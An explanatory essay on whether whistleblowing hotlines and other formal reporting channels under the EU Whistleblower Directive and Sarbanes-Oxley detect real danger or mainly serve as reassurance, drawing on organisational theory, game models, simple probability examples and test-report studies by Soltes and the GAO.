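# Do formal insider reporting channels warn of danger or only reassure?

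## What a reporting channel is, and what counts as a warning

A reporting channel is a formal route through which people inside an organisation can report wrongdoing or danger, such as a telephone line, a web form, an office or a public authority. Most sizeable employers in the European Union must have one, as must almost every company listed on an American stock exchange. The law requires these channels because people who work for an organisation are often the first to know when it endangers the public, and they have a lot to lose by speaking up.

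The outcome is much less certain. Some reports lead to an investigation and a repair. Others are filed and nobody acts on them, and then the channel serves mainly to persuade boards, investors, regulators and the public that somebody is watching. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because organizations advertise the channel to staff the same way in both cases.

A worker in a meat-packing plant who sees colleagues putting new dates on old meat can fill in a form on the company's intranet. This is an internal channel, meaning one run by or for the organisation that the report is about. She can also telephone the national food safety authority, which is an external channel, or send photographs to a newspaper, which is public disclosure. Strictly speaking, public disclosure is not a reporting channel, because nobody at the newspaper has a duty to acknowledge or investigate her message.

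The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the Directive for short, lets an employer have its internal channel run by a third party, such as a platform provider, an outside law firm or a trade union's representatives. External recipients include courts, police, specialist regulators and ombudsmen. Some Union bodies also run their own channels, including the European Anti-Fraud Office and, more recently, the Commission's AI Office.

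### What the Directive requires

Member States had until 17 December 2021 to write the Directive into national law, with two more years for the duty on firms with 50 to 249 workers. According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), all 27 have now done so, many of them late, but none is fully compliant. The Directive covers breaches of Union law in fields such as food, product safety, transport, nuclear safety, the environment and financial services. It also covers conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, and breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will. A danger that involves no such breach is not covered unless a country's own law goes further.

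| Duty | Internal channel | External channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Private employers with 50 or more workers; public bodies | Authorities that each Member State designates |
| Acknowledgement | Within seven days | Within seven days, unless the reporter asks for none or a reply could expose them |
| Follow-up | Diligent | Diligent |
| Feedback | Within three months | Within three months, or six in duly justified cases |
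| Final outcome of an investigation | No separate duty in the articles | The authority must tell the reporter, under national procedures |
| Yearly statistics to the Commission | None | Yes, on conditions |

The 50-worker threshold has exceptions. Firms covered by certain sectoral acts, in financial services for example, need a channel whatever their size. A Member State may extend the duty to other small firms after a risk assessment, and may exempt small municipalities and public bodies with fewer than 50 workers. Under the Directive, each Member State decides whether companies or authorities must accept anonymous reports.

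The deadlines apply only to messages to the reporter. "Feedback" means telling the reporter what action the recipient has taken or envisages, and why. Under the preamble, a company still deciding after three months should write to tell the reporter so. "Follow-up" means checking the claim and, where relevant, dealing with the breach, but it can also mean closing the procedure. So a recipient can acknowledge the packer's report, assess it, close it and write back to her, all on time, with the meat still on sale. That may be the right result if she was mistaken, but the dates alone do not show whether she was.

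Article 27(2) of the Directive requires figures on results, but its wording leaves wide gaps. Every year Member States must send the Commission the number of reports that competent authorities (the designated public bodies) received, the number of investigations and proceedings that followed, with their outcome, and the estimated financial damage and the sums recovered. These figures are due only if they "are available at a central level", so a country whose food, tax and aviation authorities each keep their own tally may have nothing to send. Damage and recoveries also need to be reported only "if ascertained". The article covers only external reports, although the Directive's preamble cites studies in which most whistleblowers report internally. Companies must keep a record of every report, but the Directive does not require them to publish a count. The Commission was due to submit an evaluation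 drawing on these statistics by 17 December 2025 and was still working on it the following spring.

### Why American companies have hotlines

American hotlines owe a great deal to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting and auditing, and for letting employees submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, explained in its 2003 rule that managers may lack the incentive to report their own questionable practices, and that formal procedures should alert the committee before a problem has serious consequences. The SEC declined to prescribe any particular procedure.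 The minority who wanted it to were mainly consultants and firms selling such services, along with several representatives of investors. *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2005) noted that neither the Act nor the rules explained what a committee must do with a complaint after receiving it.

Criminal law also encourages companies to set up reporting channels. Chapter Eight of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which dates from 1991, lets a convicted organisation earn a lighter sentence if it had an effective compliance programme. One criterion is that the organisation must "have and publicize" a system through which employees can report without fear of retaliation (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2010). Few companies ever receive this credit, though. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* lists 110 organisations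 for fiscal year 2025, of which about 36, or a third, were sentenced under the fine provisions to which the credit belongs.

Prosecutors' discretion probably matters more to a company's lawyers. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020), the effectiveness of a company's programme helps determine the form of any prosecution or settlement, the size of the penalty and later obligations such as an outside monitor. The same guidance treats a trusted way to report anonymously or confidentially as a "hallmark" of good design, as Bloomberg Law's *Confidential Reporting of Misconduct Is Key Under DOJ Guidance* noted. The department kept effectiveness among the factors in its September 2024 update. Prosecutors look at the programme both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges, so a company has reason to build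 a channel before anything goes wrong and to improve it afterwards.

### The stages a warning must pass

Between a problem and its correction lie six steps, and a report can die at any of them.

1. Someone notices. No channel helps with a problem that every insider takes for normal practice.
2. That person reports it. Fear of retaliation stops many people. So does doubt that reporting will achieve anything, which the European Union's preamble lists among the main deterrents.
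3. The right people receive it. A worker may tell her line manager, or write to the wrong agency, which under the Directive must pass the report on within a reasonable time.
4. The recipient assesses it, deciding whether the claim is credible, serious and within their remit. National law may let an authority close a report here as clearly minor, or as a repetition of an old one.
5. Someone investigates, with access to the evidence and enough independence from the people accused.
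6. Someone with the power to correct the problem does so. The preamble foresees cases in which an internal enquiry confirms a breach and the company still takes no appropriate action.

The useful measure of a channel is its sensitivity, the share of real, serious problems for which it produces a warning that someone acts on. Sensitivity is the product of the chances that a report passes each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. In an invented example with six steps, a channel where 90% get through each step catches 53% of problems. At 80% it catches 26%, so a company can do fairly well at every step and still miss most serious problems.

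Real figures for the second step can be far lower. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* cites a 2017 survey in which 5% of Europeans had experienced or witnessed corruption, and 81% of those had not reported it. If one employee sees a problem and has a 19% chance of reporting it, sensitivity cannot exceed 19%, however well the report is handled. More witnesses help, because one report may be enough. If five people each have a 19% chance of reporting and decide independently, at least one will report about 65% of the time. But colleagues who fear the same manager do not decide independently, so 65% is optimistic. The survey also asked the general public about corruption, so its figure is not a reporting rate for safety hazards in a factory.

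A warning must also arrive in time. Lead time is the interval between a report's arrival and the moment the problem becomes known by another route or does harm. If customers are already in hospital when the packer's form arrives, her report may help to convict someone, but it came too late to warn anyone. Many other reports aren't warnings because they concern quarrels over shifts or a colleague's manners, and Member States may send purely personal grievances to other procedures. A substantiated report is one that the recipient found wholly or partly correct, but it may concern something as minor as an inflated taxi receipt. In an internal channel, the recipient who makes that finding works for, or on behalf of, the organisation under suspicion.

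Counts of reports are therefore a poor measure of sensitivity. The Article 27(2) statistics cover reports received, investigations and outcomes, but not the problems that insiders saw and kept to themselves, so they lack the denominator needed to calculate sensitivity.

### Protecting the reporter and acting on the report

Whistleblowing law has two purposes that are easily confused. One is to protect the reporter from harm. The Directive bans many forms of retaliation, from dismissal and demotion to blacklisting and psychiatric referral, and it covers anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe that the report was true. If a worker shows in court that she reported and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. In the United States, section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley lets employees of public companies sue over retaliation in securities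 fraud cases (Journal of Accountancy, 2010). A separate provision, section 301, requires complaint procedures.

The other job is to get something done about the meat, and the law does less to enforce this. Article 23 of the Directive requires penalties for hindering a report, retaliating, bringing vexatious proceedings and breaching confidentiality. It requires none for receiving a report and doing nothing, though countries may add their own. But if the worker reported to an authority, directly or after trying her employer, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline, she may go public and keep her protection. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger, or that an authority would probably fail to act or would expose her to retaliation.

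A reporting channel can protect the person who reports without getting the danger dealt with, and the reverse is also possible. A packer who reports her plant for changing dates may keep her job, with full back pay, while the plant goes on changing them. An anonymous tip may force a recall within days, but the man who sent it may lose his job when his manager works out who he was. Much of the evidence on whistleblowing concerns only protection: retaliation cases won and lost, comparisons of statutes, and surveys about fear. This evidence bears on whether people report, which matters a good deal, but not on what recipients do with the reports. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's judgement that no Member State fully complies largely concerns protection, and it could be true even if authorities acted on every sound report they received.

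### The warning and reassurance hypotheses

The warning hypothesis is that channels mainly bring real problems to the attention of people who can act, early enough for action to matter. The reassurance hypothesis is that channels mainly lead others to believe that problems would surface, whether or not they would.

If channels warn of danger, organisations should respond to a report according to its content. Serious, well-evidenced claims should lead to investigations more often than weak ones, even when the accused is a senior manager. Researchers who send in fictitious reports as a test should get competent answers. Organisations with good channels should learn of their problems sooner than comparable organisations without them.

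If channels mainly reassure, companies would put most of their effort into the parts outsiders can see, such as the phone number on the poster and the acknowledgement on day seven. They would set up channels when prosecutors or investors look for them, and would get credit for having a channel without anyone checking how well it works. Organisational researchers call this gap between displayed structure and daily practice "decoupling". Inquiries into disasters would also keep finding reports that somebody had received and closed. That last sign can mislead, because inquiries leave out the disasters that reports prevented.

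Many of the facts that organisations publish don't help to decide whether a channel warns of danger or only reassures, because they fit both hypotheses. Examples are that the channel exists, that staff know about it, that reports come in and that replies go out on time.

A single channel can both warn and reassure. In a note on the draft Directive, the Council of the European Union (2019) encouraged insiders to report internally first because this helps resolve risks early and prevents unjustified damage to reputations from public disclosure. The final preamble likewise gives two reasons for providing feedback, which are that it builds trust in the system and makes "unnecessary" public disclosures less likely. Whether a disclosure was unnecessary depends on whether the company fixed the problem, but a polite reply can keep a worker from going to the press either way.

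A channel also has to reassure people somewhat before it can warn of danger. People report when they believe it will do some good, so a channel that nobody trusts receives no reports, however well its staff would have handled them. The belief that a channel works can also prevent harm directly, since a supervisor who expects the hotline to expose him may decide not to alter the dates. A lack of reports can therefore mean that the hotline is working, but it could equally mean that employees are afraid to use it. The balance between warning and reassurance may also vary by type of problem within the same company. For example, a hotline can catch a driver's fuel theft within a week and never receive a report about the finance director.

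## Theory: why a channel may reassure without warning

A company's reporting channel can reassure more than it warns even if nobody there means to deceive anyone. Sociologists, economists and lawyers have explained how this happens, but they disagree about companies' motives. The disagreement matters because a remedy for dishonest companies may do nothing for sincere ones.

### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal offices, programmes and procedures to win acceptance from outsiders. The usual explanation was that formal structure coordinates complicated work, but researchers kept finding that daily work departed from the formal structure.

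In their account, laws, professions and public opinion establish certain structures as something any responsible organisation should have. People then assume these structures are valuable, whether or not anyone has measured their results. Organisations adopt them partly because they would look negligent without them. One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which helps protect an organisation from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

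Problems arise when the general rule conflicts with the work. Managers could refuse the structure, but they would lose the support it brings. They could admit that it doesn't fit or promise to reform it, but either would concede that the present arrangement is inadequate. So they keep the structure and let the work proceed independently of it, which is called decoupling. To hide the gap, they inspect little and avoid data on results. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

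Such an organisation holds together because its members assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith. Outsiders such as boards of trustees, accrediting bodies and government agencies share this assumption. They tend to accept the structure at face value because doing so keeps relations steadier than inspecting it would.

A hotline fits badly into this arrangement because investigating a report is a form of inspection, and the investigator has to start from the possibility that a colleague has not acted in good faith. The theory therefore predicts that a company will readily advertise the number but be reluctant to open a case, especially one that touches on how it actually operates. Hotlines across an industry will look much alike but differ widely in how staff handle reports. Companies will publish call volumes and reply times more readily than hazards removed, and few will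 invite an outsider to test the hotline. The theory also predicts that regulators won't press companies very hard. The gaps in the Directive's Article 27(2) statistics fit that last prediction, though ordinary administrative difficulty could explain them just as well.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to go furthest where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A customer can examine a car and a court can find it defective, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A hotline's main product is prevented harm, which is harder to examine than either. Still, their paper only illustrates its propositions, largely with examples from schools, hospitals and public agencies, and doesn't test them. It also predates the laws that made hotlines common.

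### How courts came to accept the structure as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the argument to employment discrimination law. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman 1990) traced the spread of formal grievance procedures for non-union employees to the civil rights mandates of the 1960s. Large employers, those close to the public sphere and those with a separate personnel department were more exposed to the new expectations, and so adopted the procedures sooner. None of these characteristics measures how badly an employer treated its staff. If hotlines spread in the same way, the earliest adopters would be the most visible companies, which need not be the most dangerous ones.

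Edelman and her co-authors later extended this into a longer chain of events.

1. Congress bans discrimination in broad terms and does not specify which internal structures an employer must have.
2. Employers create visible ones, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure, and these spread until they seem normal.
3. Managers keep control of what the structures do. They may give the office no authority to change decisions, or recast a complaint about racism as a clash of personalities.
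4. Employers' lawyers cite the structures in court. Employees and their own lawyers may also come to believe that a formal procedure amounts to compliance.
5. Judges, most of whom have held leadership roles in organisations and represented large ones, infer from the procedure's presence that the employer did not discriminate.

Employers then have even more reason to build the same structures. This theory is called "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) illustrated it with a case study of discrimination grievance procedures, which are the structures most like a hotline in this literature.

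Evidence for the last step comes from *When organizations rule*, in which Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned the employer's structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them, meaning that the judge inferred non-discrimination without explicitly examining whether the structures were adequate. Deference grew over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's intent.

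Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same body of opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise leaned more towards plaintiffs, so sympathy with business is unlikely to explain it. Some of the link may run the other way, though, because a judge who has already decided for the employer can cite its grievance procedure to support the ruling.

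The theory predicts that courts, prosecutors and regulators will give a company credit for having a hotline and the paperwork for it, especially when they have to judge something they cannot observe, such as whether executives wanted to hear bad news. It also predicts that handlers will reclassify reports of danger as personnel disputes. A handler would record the meat packer's claim about false dates as friction with her supervisor. A researcher with access to the files could check this by comparing the original reports with the categories handlers chose. Deference may well be weaker in food safety than in discrimination law, because a laboratory can test meat but not an employer's motives.

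### Cosmetic compliance

Everyone in Edelman's chain could be sincere, but the law professor Kimberly Krawiec reached a similar conclusion by looking at companies' self-interest. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she pointed out that American law in many fields reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show "effective" internal compliance structures. A company can easily copy the outward signs of such a structure, and a court will struggle to establish afterwards whether it worked. Under the Sentencing Guidelines of the time, failure to detect the offence in question did not by itself make a programme ineffective. That is reasonable, since no programme catches everything, but it greatly weakens the most obvious evidence of failure.

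Suppose a fraud would bring a company $10 million, with a 30% chance that investigators catch it and a fine of $40 million if they do. The expected fine is $12 million, so the fraud would lose money on average. Now suppose the court would halve the fine if the company had a hotline, which costs $100,000. The expected fine drops to $6 million, and the fraud earns an average of $3.9 million after paying for the hotline, even if nobody answers the calls.

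Krawiec gave two reasons why a company might want a hotline that reassures without warning. Breaking the law can be profitable when penalties are low or detection is patchy. Or managers may collect the gains from breaking the law while bearing few of the losses, in which case the hotline misleads shareholders too.

Honest companies also buy more compliance machinery, because an employee might one day break the law and courts treat a company harshly if it has less than its industry norm. The lawyers and consultants who help define what counts as effective compliance also sell it. A visible compliance measure can separate honest companies from dishonest ones only if it costs the dishonest ones more. A telephone line costs both the same, while acting on the calls costs a dishonest company more.

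The liability explanation gives a sharper prediction than decoupling does. If companies fake their channels to reduce liability, they should improve whatever enforcers examine and neglect the rest, so their behaviour should change fairly quickly once prosecutors start reading case files instead of policy documents. If Meyer and Rowan are right, change would come more slowly, because enforcers also tend to take structures on trust. The Justice Department already tells prosecutors in its guidance to consider effectiveness, so a lot depends on how closely they examine it.

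Krawiec wrote that most managers no doubt want to prevent violations and may use their compliance structures to do so. Her evidence, drawn from research available in 2003, concerned codes of conduct and compliance programmes in general, so it doesn't show that hotlines in particular are useless.

### Reporting under threat

A company that wants to catch wrongdoing can still silence its staff by acting too consistently on what they report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show this with a three-player game. A principal (the meat plant's owner) wants to stop misconduct, an agent (the plant manager) may be committing it, and a monitor (the packer) knows whether he is. The owner cannot verify what the packer tells her, and the manager can credibly threaten to punish the packer if the owner intervenes.

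Suppose the owner inspects whenever the packer reports and never otherwise. The manager doesn't see the report, but he can infer from any inspection that she made one. He threatens to retaliate against her if inspectors arrive. As long as she keeps quiet, no inspectors come and he never has to carry out the threat. Anonymous reporting doesn't protect her if she is the only person who could have known about the problem.

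The remedy is to make an inspection a less reliable sign that someone reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner inspects after 70% of reports and, at random, in 30% of cases without one. If the manager punishes the packer after every inspection, she faces a 30% risk of punishment if she stays silent and a 70% risk if she reports. Reporting now adds 40 percentage points to her risk instead of 100. In 30% of the cases where she stays silent, the manager must either punish her even though she obeyed him or let the threat lapse. He also can't be sure that an inspection means she reported. If he had put the chance that she reported at 10%, an inspection raises it only to about 21%.

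Under the blurred policy, the owner leaves 30% of reports without an inspection and spends money on inspections that no report prompted. The policy can still be worthwhile. If the original threat leaves only 5% of witnesses willing to report, the fully responsive owner inspects 5% of the plants with a problem. If half of the witnesses report under the blurred policy, she inspects 50% of those plants, although random inspections alone would have reached 30%. Economists have since tried this kind of protected reporting in a field experiment.

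This doesn't mean that a recipient should discard reports. The danger comes from responding visibly only after reports, so quiet checks, or a visit timed to look routine, may avoid it. The owner must also stick to her policy, which is harder in practice. A company that deliberately chose not to inspect after a sound report would find that hard to defend to a court, let alone to an injured customer.

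The model also implies that fewer reports need not mean less misconduct. A plant with two reports a year may be better run than one with twenty, or its employees may be more afraid of their manager. When the owner protects reporters better, reports can go up while misconduct goes down. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the owner can still use unverifiable reports to evaluate a policy, provided she accounts for how the policy itself changes what people report. Comparing raw counts from two plants, or from the same plant before and after a reform, doesn't account for this.

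Extra witnesses may help only a little, because an offender can affect what each of them knows. The preliminary paper *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences and witnesses who fear retaliation. In the model, if a court pools the accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence, and a conviction brings severe punishment, reports can become almost worthless as evidence and offences remain frequent. This is partly because offenders act so that if one witness has seen an offence, another is less likely to have seen one.

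### How much silence proves

Boards and regulators are inclined to take a quiet hotline as good news. How good the news is depends on the channel's sensitivity.

We can merge the six steps from the first section into four and give each an invented probability. Someone recognises the problem (0.5) and reports it (0.4), the recipient passes the report to an investigator (0.5), and the investigation leads to a correction (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.05, so the channel produces a warning that someone acts on for 5% of serious problems. "Silence" here means that the board hears of no such warning, though the channel may well have received reports that were dropped along the way.

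Now imagine 1,000 companies, of which 10% have a serious problem, and assume that there are no false alarms.

| | Sensitivity 5% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a serious problem | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, companies where the channel gives a warning | 5 | 60 |
| Silent companies in total | 995 | 940 |
| Silent companies with a serious problem | 95 | 40 |
| Chance of a problem, given silence | 9.5% | 4.3% |

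If *p* is the chance of a problem beforehand and *s* is the channel's sensitivity, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). With the weak channel, silence lowers the board's estimate from 10% to about 9.5%, a change too small to be of much use. With the better channel, the estimate falls by more than half. But a channel needs about an 88% success rate at each of the four stages to reach 60% sensitivity.

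False alarms make silence even less informative. If the weak channel also raised an alarm at 5% of sound companies, it would be silent equally often at sound and unsound companies, and silence would leave the chance that a company is unsound at exactly 10%.

Years of silence are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose a problem persists for ten years and the weak channel has an independent 5% chance of catching it each year. Ten silent years would lower the chance that a problem exists to about 6.2%, which is weaker evidence than a single silent year from the better channel. Even this overstates the evidence, because the reasons for silence tend to last. If the packer is afraid of her manager this year, she will probably be afraid of him next year too.

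A weak channel does most of its harm when its audience believes it is strong. Suppose an outside inspection costs $60,000 and would prevent a $1 million loss if there is a serious problem. A board that overrates its hotline puts the chance of a serious problem at 4.3%, expects the inspection to save $43,000, and cancels it. The true chance is 9.5%, so the expected saving was $95,000 and the board should have gone ahead. If the board had known that the hotline catches one serious problem in twenty, it would have paid for the inspection, and the hotline would have done little harm beyond its running costs.

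Small successes make this mistake easier to make. Directors who have seen the hotline catch a fuel thief may assume it would work as well against a senior executive, but its sensitivity to serious problems is what matters to them.

### Whether a quiet or symbolic channel can still work

The calculation fixed the chance of a serious problem at 10%, but a hotline may lower that chance by deterring wrongdoing. Suppose deterrence cuts it to 4%. A silent company then has about a 3.8% chance of a serious problem, even if its channel would catch only 5% of the problems that occur. That is slightly lower than the chance at a silent company whose channel catches 60% of problems but deters nobody.

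This deterrent effect depends on what potential wrongdoers inside the company believe. A plant manager who has watched three reports about his colleagues come to nothing knows more about the hotline than the board does. An empty threat might therefore stop deterring potential wrongdoers while directors still believe in it. Confidentiality could delay this, since the manager may never learn how many reports the company ignored. Deterrence also affects only choices, so fear of a hotline may stop a supervisor from hiding a crack in a pressure vessel but will not prevent the crack itself.

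Intimidation also keeps reports low, so researchers would need a measure of wrongdoing that doesn't depend on reports, such as laboratory tests on randomly chosen packs of meat, or surprise audits. If the hotline deters wrongdoing, these checks should find less of it after the hotline's introduction than at comparable companies without one. If reports are rare but the tests find as many false dates as elsewhere, something other than deterrence is keeping reports low. Researchers can also look for deterrence in public enforcement programmes.

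Another defence is that a hotline set up for show may become real. The person hired to run it may take the job seriously, and some of the employees who learn the number begin to expect answers. Meyer and Rowan allowed for something like this when they called the confidence that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent". Their reason was that people who publicly commit to a structure often work behind the scenes to make things run properly. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, likewise asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective.

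Research on discrimination suggests that outside accountability may be one such condition. Krieger and colleagues cite findings that agreements with goals and timetables, for which a federal agency held employers accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little and may have harmed minority groups. By analogy, a hotline might be more effective if its staff had to explain to someone outside the management chain what happened to each serious report, since hiring and habit alone may not be enough.

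To test this defence, researchers would have to follow the same channels for years. Growth in staff and calls would be weak evidence, since an office with no influence can also grow. Stronger evidence would be investigators gaining the power to open records without the accused manager's consent, and a rising share of well-evidenced reports, including reports about executives, ending in a correction. Researchers could also compare companies that adopted a hotline under legal pressure with companies that chose to have one. If the first group handles reports worse at first but catches up, structures built for show can become real. If the gap persists, that favours Edelman and Krawiec. Some researchers have already searched companies' hotline records for signs of symbolic use.

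## Test reports and experiments on how channels respond

A researcher who sends a made-up report through a channel knows what it claimed and when it arrived, so she can often see where it got lost. Records of real reports are less help, because recipients may never have recorded the reports they ignored. But test reports can't measure how many employees keep quiet out of fear, because the sender has no job to lose. Researchers have to study that in other ways.

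### Four questions for company hotlines

In 2017 Soltes, a Harvard Business School researcher, tested the reporting hotlines of large American companies. For *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), he drew 250 companies at random from 685 eligible members of the S&P 500 and S&P 400 share indices. He read what each company told staff about anonymity, checked whether he could reach its hotline, and sent fictitious inquiries to companies that accepted them online. He writes that the inquiries went to nearly 250 firms, but his tables show that each went to between 152 and 164, for a total of 638 inquiries.

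The four inquiries read like messages from a worried employee:

- **Bribery.** A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school. The council decides on zoning, and the company will probably need his support. A colleague suggests having someone else at the school make the request "officially". Is it all right to go ahead?
- **Accounting manipulation.** Last quarter's late invoices are eating into this quarter's budget. The supervisor suggests holding back a similar amount of invoices this quarter. Should the employee do so?
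- **Harassment.** A photo on Facebook shows someone from the company at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign. Does that violate company policy?
- **Discrimination.** An employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons sees colleagues win favour by drinking with a client. The supervisor says he will staff accounts with the people who best suit the client. What should the employee do?

Soltes had two reasons for asking for guidance instead of reporting an offence. First, a company deals with a report in private and often won't tell the employee what it did, whereas a request for advice calls for an answer, which a researcher can read and time. Second, the university's lawyers worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement so that someone acts on it and suffers a loss. A vague question about something still undecided, hedged with words like "suppose",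 gave a company little reason to pay for an investigation.

He had also planned to report by telephone. But in pilot calls, the message a company received depended heavily on who took it down, and one company's line cut him off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. So he sent the inquiries through web forms or, failing that, by email. He tested the telephone lines only by calling to ask whether he could report anonymously.

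Soltes gave each company two weeks to respond. He discarded automatic acknowledgements and recorded how quickly the first real reply came, how long it was and what it advised. If a company asked for more details, he didn't supply them.

### Broken links and prompt replies

Soltes met at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 companies, a fifth of the sample. He couldn't test another 19, some of which kept the contact details behind a staff login. Only two of the 53 obstacles were disconnected telephone lines. Forty-three were on the web. Most often, the company's link led to the general home page of an outside hotline provider, which didn't show the company's staff where to report. Some web forms required a location but did not list the company's real ones. One mailbox described as anonymous accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the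 phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

The 20% includes companies that employees could still reach. Only four companies had more than one obstacle, so a persistent employee who found a broken web page could often have telephoned instead.

Thirty-three companies, or 13% of the sample, discouraged anonymous reports, typically by urging staff to give their names. Some of them may also be among the companies with obstacles to reporting. Asking for names can be reasonable, because an investigator can question a named person more easily. But the practice was more common at companies whose characteristics predicted weak internal controls, and at companies with more recent violations. The obstacles, by contrast, were more common where Soltes's model predicted fewer control weaknesses. That looks more like neglect than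 sabotage, and Soltes suggests that companies may set up working hotlines and then fail to maintain them.

Companies did much better at answering.

| Inquiry | Companies | No reply within two weeks, or closed without one | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 days |
| Accounting manipulation | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 days |
| Harassment | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 days |
| Discrimination | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 days |

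Soltes reports that companies answered more than 90% of inquiries in time, but his own counts, 574 of 638, come to just under 90%.

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020), the version published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, has the same headline figures as the working paper. It again reports obstacles at one-fifth of firms, and it says that about 10% did not respond in time, where the working paper gave the share that did. The emphasis changed, however. The 2018 abstract concluded that claims of companies routinely disregarding allegations were overstated, while the 2020 abstract omits this and ends with the differences between hotlines on paper and in practice. The 2020 abstract also does not mention anonymity, so the 13% is best cited as a working-paper figure.

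The content of the companies' replies is more informative than their speed. Most companies asked for more details before advising on the parking lot, but 46 answered outright, split almost evenly between yes and no. On the invoices, one company warned of "a form of financial fraud", while another saw nothing wrong as long as the accounts showed the amounts owed. Of the replies signed by a named person, 18% treated the invoices as serious, compared with 4% of the other replies.

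Two of the 161 companies sent the invoice question to human resources. Edelman's theory predicts this relabelling, but two cases are too few to show a pattern. Other companies took the question to a senior finance executive, and one hired an outside forensics expert. A company that wanted only to reassure its staff would have had no reason to pay for one.

The evidence therefore gives some support to both views. Companies would have found many of the broken links if anyone there had tried them, and Meyer and Rowan would have expected nobody to try. The replies are harder to explain as ceremony, especially where the handler consulted someone who knew the accounts. But most replies took very little effort, and a company that cared only about appearances would also write back to an employee within the week.

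### From an answer to an investigation

A prompt reply does not show that an investigation would follow. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, whose ethics hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager wrote that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the usable ones. The company later found more than seven hotline calls about one theft scheme, going back two years. The scheme cost it over $100,000, and investigating the first call properly might have limited the loss to $7,000. ADT could still have passed Soltes's test in those years if someone was answering the messages.

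The questions were also easy to handle. In each, an employee politely asked for permission or advice, and none accused an executive or threatened a profitable line of business. Sampling large companies probably improved the results too, since they are more likely to have dedicated compliance staff. A tenth of inquiries went without a timely answer even under these conditions, so the rate could well be higher for awkward reports at smaller companies.

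An experiment tested a much more threatening allegation on people who decide whether to investigate. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), 83 experienced audit committee members read a claim of financial reporting misconduct by corporate executives, judged its credibility and decided how much to spend investigating it. They found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to commit resources to them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's summary. A study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies found much the same.

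These directors were responding to a written case and had no real company to protect. Trusting an anonymous report less can also be reasonable, since the investigator may be unable to question its author. Still, this lower trust can cancel the benefit of anonymity. In a hypothetical example, anonymity doubles the share of witnesses who report from 20% to 40%, but halves the chance that a report is investigated from 60% to 30%. Either way, 12% of the problems lead to an investigation.

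### Ten false complaints to a public authority

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had much more freedom than Soltes. Between July 2008 and March 2009 they tested the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the minimum wage, overtime and child labour rules. GAO's *Department of Labor* (2009) describes how some investigators posed as workers with a complaint. When the division followed up, others posed as the employers, using scripts based on real cases. This let GAO follow a complaint past the first reply and see whether the division's staff pressed an employer who refused to pay.

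| What happened | Complaints |
|---|---|
| The division investigated properly | 1 |
| The division never entered the complaint in its database | 5 |
| Staff recorded "agreed to pay", though the worker told them no money had come | 2 |
| An investigator rejected the complaint, citing a tax record he could not have seen | 1 |
| Staff gave up when the employer admitted the violation but refused to pay | 1 |

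The one success involved two complaints about the same invented employer. Staff linked them, opened a full investigation and drove out to the address when the employer stopped returning calls. Of 115 calls to field offices, 87 went straight to voicemail. A caller posing as a convenience store clerk left seven messages without getting a reply, and an investigator told a caller posing as a dishwasher that work on his case would begin in "8 to 10 months".

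The GAO official in charge, Gregory Kutz, said the division had mishandled nine of the ten complaints, as the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported. That tally matches GAO's case list, but two of the nine are open to dispute. In the last case listed, a staff member promptly called the employer, asked her to pay and, when she refused, told the worker he could sue. The department defended such telephone mediation as a way to help many workers cheaply, and said it could never investigate every complaint.

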